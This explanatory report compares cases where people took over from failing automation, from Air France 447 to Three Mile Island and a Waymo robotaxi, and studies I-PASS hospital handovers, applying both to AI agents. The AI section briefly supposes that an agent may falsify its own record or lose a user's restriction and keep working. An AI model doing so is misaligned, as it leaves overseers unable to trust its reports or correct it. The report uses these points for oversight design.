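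Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. An agent that moves a shop's orders would probably not count as high-risk even then, so Article 14 would not cover the engineer who takes over from it.

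## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares 11 takeovers by the six kinds of information set out at the start: the condition of the process, the controller state, the recent history, what has failed and what can still be trusted, standing restrictions and promises, and who has control. The time given is how long people had before harm occurred or, if nobody was harmed, how long the problem lasted.

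| Case | Missing information | Did people know they had taken over? | Time | What restored the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006, 1985 | Controller state; later, what they could trust | Yes | About 3 minutes | The view outside, below the cloud |
| Air France 447, 2009 | What had failed; for the captain, recent history | Yes | 4 minutes 23 seconds | Speeds returned after a minute, but the crew never found the fault |
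| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Condition (water level); what had failed; order of events | For the pumps, but not for the valve | 2 hours 22 minutes | Possibly a newcomer's check of pipe temperatures |
| Ohio, 2003 | What had failed; condition of the grid | No | About an hour after the first line was lost | Telephone calls from outside |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | Standing restrictions; what had failed | No | Nearly 11 hours | A driver's report |
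| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Condition (position and direction) | Yes | About 20 minutes | Nothing before the collision |
| Überlingen, 2002 | What was switched off | In part | About 2½ minutes after the missing warning was due | The controller's own look at the radar, 43 seconds before the collision |
| London, 2026 | Flight data, including promises to other controllers | Yes | Nearly 7 hours | Direct coordination, then reloaded data |
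| Aratere, 2024 | Controller state; how to take control | They knew the autopilot still had control | Under 2 minutes | Nothing in time; the override levers worked without it |
| Matthew Flinders III, 2025 | What had failed; how to take control | Yes | More than 8 hours | The master saw a reading change |
| Waymo in Austin, 2026 | Condition (the bus's signals) | Unclear whether the worker knew the answer would release the car | No deadline, as the car had stopped | Nothing before the car moved |

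AI agents have no row because the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to reconstruct the agents' work, not continue it.

### Patterns and exceptions

The most common gap, found in seven of the 11 cases, was that people did not know what had failed or what they could still trust. This report selected cases because information was missing, so that proportion does not show how common the gap is in takeovers generally. A better fault message would not have helped the hostler in Kuala Lumpur, who knew that both computers had failed, or the Aratere's helmsman, whose autopilot was working as designed.

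Standing restrictions and promises were lost where people relied on a computer to keep them, as on the Cambrian line and in London. Drivers on the Cambrian line also had paper notices, but these were a weak backup. Kuala Lumpur differed because the reservation that held the second train survived the computer failure, and staff then lifted it because they were wrong about where a train was.

False indications often did more harm than blank ones. The valve light at Three Mile Island and the green flags in Wales kept trained people from looking further for hours. At Forsmark, the operators could see that they had lost their readings, and they restored the power within 22 minutes. Ohio and Überlingen are exceptions, because the main problem in both control rooms was a warning that never came. The harm depends on whether people notice that information is missing, and they are more likely to miss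 the absence of a warning than a blank screen.

Frequent alarms can also hide a failure. In 2009 a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect, and nine people died. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues quote the NTSB's view that nobody could have expected the operators to see the collision coming, because the system routinely generated so many track-circuit alarms.

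The missing fact often came from someone outside the original team, such as the telephone callers in Ohio or the driver in Wales. The captain of Air France 447 also joined after the problem began, but he had less than three minutes before the crash. Before the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but could not reach Zurich by phone.

### Skill, workload, surprise and procedures

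Lost skill, heavy workload, surprise and poor procedures could each explain several of these accidents, even if the operators had all the information they needed. One way to separate these causes from missing information is to ask whether a skilled, rested and unhurried person with the same displays would also have made mistakes.

The Cambrian line is the clearest case of lost information in the table. More skill or time would not have changed the colour of the flags, but a better procedure, such as the later check of the data log, would have exposed the fault.

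The Jetstream crash at Columbus best supports lack of skill as the explanation, because the captain's instruments showed the falling airspeed. The evidence from Air France 447 is mixed, since poor handling explains the first ten seconds better than the minutes that followed. The master of the Matthew Flinders III had about 40 years at sea, but could not have worked out from general skill what three unlabelled switches did.

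Workload explains a 2011 incident on the same Welsh railway better than missing information does, because the driver had a warning. A passenger train ran onto a level crossing at Llanbadarn while the barriers were raised, though nobody was on the crossing. According to Ahmadi Rad and colleagues, the driver was concentrating on the cab display to monitor the speed and change operating mode, and noticed a flashing red signal too late. But the investigators also criticised the lack of a link between the crossing and the cab display. Such a link might have put the warning where the driver was looking. At Überlingen the controller was overloaded and also lacked a warning, so the two explanations cannot be separated there.

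Surprise is a plausible explanation when people have only seconds or a few minutes, as on the Aratere, but it cannot explain why the crew of the Matthew Flinders III still had not found the fault after eight hours.

Information was often missing because procedures were poor, so the two explanations are largely compatible. Zurich's written instructions, for example, did not list what each desk would lose. In a 1996 accident at Shady Grove, near Washington, by contrast, a metro driver knew about the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. Trains were sliding past stations on a snowy day, and the driver asked to turn off the automatic speed control but did not get permission. The train entered the station too fast and hit a stationary one.

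### Successful takeovers leave few records

Investigators study takeovers that went wrong, which makes it hard to tell how much missing information raises the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 takeovers produce 10 accidents, and that people lacked a fault diagnosis in eight of the accidents. If they also lacked one in 792 of the 990 successful takeovers, there were 8 accidents in 800 takeovers without a diagnosis and 2 in 200 with one. The accident rate is 1% either way, so the diagnosis made no difference. If they lacked one in only 99 of the successful takeovers, the accident rate is 7.5% without a diagnosis and 0.2% with one. Accident reports can show how many accidents involved a missing diagnosis, but not how many successful takeovers did.

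The same problem affects estimates of human error. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) repeats an estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of ship collisions. This estimate leaves out the collisions that crews prevented.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned Lackman and Söderlund to survey events in which people had rescued a situation after automation failed. They describe two, Forsmark and a fire at the Vandellós nuclear plant in Spain. They heard many stories from experienced process industry staff about problems caught early, but had great difficulty finding written records of any. They suspect that people contribute more to safety than incident reports suggest. Their two events cannot test this, because they were picked as successes, but Lackman and Söderlund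 recommend observing normal work to find out.

At Vandellós, on 19 October 1989, a turbine failure caused an oil fire and a hydrogen explosion. The fire melted the pipes that carried compressed air to most of the plant's valves and destroyed the internal communication system. But every air-driven valve had a wheel for turning it by hand, and the staff had restored cooling by the next day. Without the wheels, they would have had trouble doing so even with perfect information.

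Lackman and Söderlund report that a meltdown at Forsmark would have been likely if all four backup power systems had failed and nobody had acted within eight hours. Two of the four kept working, so the evidence from Forsmark is weaker than it first appears.

Among the cases in the table, Air France 447 has the best comparison group, the 17 similar events that BEA examined. The crews in those events rarely used the right procedure either, so failing to identify the fault did not usually lead to a crash, though it may have made one more likely.

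### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in its inner left engine. Fragments damaged about 650 wires. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes how the crew dealt with the failures that followed.

The automatic thrust stopped working, and messages filled the ECAM, the same kind of screen that listed failures on Air France 447. But the autopilot still worked, and the captain let it fly a holding pattern near the airport while the first officer worked through the procedures, which took about 50 minutes. The crew kept checking that they had enough fuel to continue.

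They also wondered whether the ECAM was faulty, because one message concerned a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the undamaged side. They called up the separate engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw and concluded that the ECAM was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message displayed had matched an actual condition. They were unsure whether the fuel system was intact, so they decided not to transfer any more fuel. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing, and a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot showed him the leak on the tail camera picture.

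Before the approach, the captain disconnected the autopilot to test how the damaged aircraft handled, then switched it back on. He had therefore already flown the damaged aircraft by hand when the autopilot disconnected by itself at about 800 feet. The aircraft landed an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

The crew lost information again on the ground, when they tried to shut down the engines and nearly all the cockpit displays went blank. The fire commander asked them to shut down the outer left engine. The first officer replied that they already had, but the engine was still running. As with the relief valve at Three Mile Island, the crew knew what command they had given but not whether it had been carried out.

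Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit because of a training exercise. The ATSB thinks the usual captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly, though perhaps more slowly. That seems fair, since the extra pilots mostly gathered information and took over lesser tasks. The working autopilot, good weather and ample fuel probably mattered more. The flight is good evidence that a crew can work out a confusing set of failures when the aircraft is stable, but a crew with four minutes could not have used the same method.

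Even this success was documented only because an engine exploded. The section on the crew's performance takes up about two of the report's 302 pages. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, so the crew's discussion of the messages was lost.

### AI systems compared with older automation

*Condition of the process.* An aircraft has to keep flying while its crew looks for a fault, whereas an engineer can often pause an AI agent and examine its files. A robotaxi can usually stop too, though the train in Kuala Lumpur could also stop. But pausing the agent does not pause everything around it. In the earlier online shop example, customers would keep placing orders.

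*Controller state.* Much of what an autopilot's user needs to know is a few exact quantities that a designer can display, such as its mode and the next turn. An agent's state includes a long running text and computations inside the model that are much harder to interpret. Its goal is also less exact. Any officer who saw the figure for the Aratere's 34-degree turn would have known what it meant, even though the turn was wrong. An instruction like "Move the orders to the new database" doesn't specify what to do with an order that has no customer number, so whoever takes over has to judge what the user wanted as well as find out what the agent did.

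An AI agent usually leaves a text record of its steps that an engineer can read immediately. The crew of China Airlines 006 had no such record of the control wheel's movements, although the flight recorder was storing one. But a record is little help if people can't read it in time, as happened at Three Mile Island, where the printer ran late, and in the Hugging Face investigation, where there were too many messages to read quickly.

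An agent can explain why it stopped, while the valve light could only be on or off. But the light was misleading in one fixed way, so an engineer could learn to correct for it. An agent's explanation can be wrong in a different way each time, and the agent may have falsified part of the record that would expose the error.

*Standing restrictions and promises.* An agent on a long job could repeat the Cambrian fault. If a user tells it at the start not to change one customer's account, and the software later shortens the running text, the agent may lose that instruction and keep working. Storing such limits outside the running text and applying them automatically would be equivalent to the non-volatile memory in Wales.

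People who take over may misjudge how much control they have. A worker in remote assistance may not realise how much depends on one answer, and someone who stops one copy or scheduled job of an agent may leave others running.

In a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions by remote operators of autonomous ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The review identifies where mistakes can arise but does not count accidents. Some remote operators decide for themselves when to take over, while others wait for an alert from the ship and have no protection if a system fails without triggering one.

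### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every shift change, so handovers are common enough to study before and after a change in how they are done. I-PASS is a standard format for these handovers. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

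*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again at the same time of year as the first measurement. Trainee doctors had workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior colleagues.

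Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so longer conversations do not explain the improvement.

The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the fall in errors. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers were the cause. The two doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it came from before or after the change. The weakest point in the causal argument is that handovers improved at all nine hospitals, while errors fell significantly at only six. The study also cannot show whether the format, the training or the feedback was mainly responsible.

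Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, half of them treating adults on general medical wards (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of spoken handovers that included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Major harm that doctors attributed to a poor handover fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

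This 47% fall is less reliable than the 2014 result because the doctors reported the harm themselves and knew about the programme. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) gives a survey response rate of 58.6%. The hospitals had also applied to take part, and several researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. They say that they designed the study before the company existed and that independent statisticians analysed the data.

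*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine handover elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. The study may have missed a modest benefit to patients, because many things besides handovers affect those outcomes. Most of the evidence also comes from trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that the use of I-PASS by more experienced doctors needs further study.

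Much of the format would suit a control room. Illness severity corresponds to the condition of the process, and the patient summary to its recent history. The written version also includes allergies, which work like standing restrictions. A control room would have to add the state of the controller, who has control, and which instruments to trust. The format would be most useful for handovers between people while a system is in degraded mode, such as a change of shift while a railway's signals are still out.

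I-PASS is less useful when a machine fails, because it relies on an outgoing doctor who understands the patient, has a few minutes and can correct a mistake when the receiver repeats the summary. FirstEnergy's alarm program could not report that it had stalled. Even between people, there may be too little time for a handover. Air France 447 hit the sea 2 minutes and 46 seconds after its captain returned to the cockpit, an interval barely longer than the average handover of one patient.

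An engineer who pauses a working agent can ask it for a summary, repeat the main points back and check its answers against the files. If the agent has crashed or lost its connection, the engineer has only what the agent recorded beforehand.
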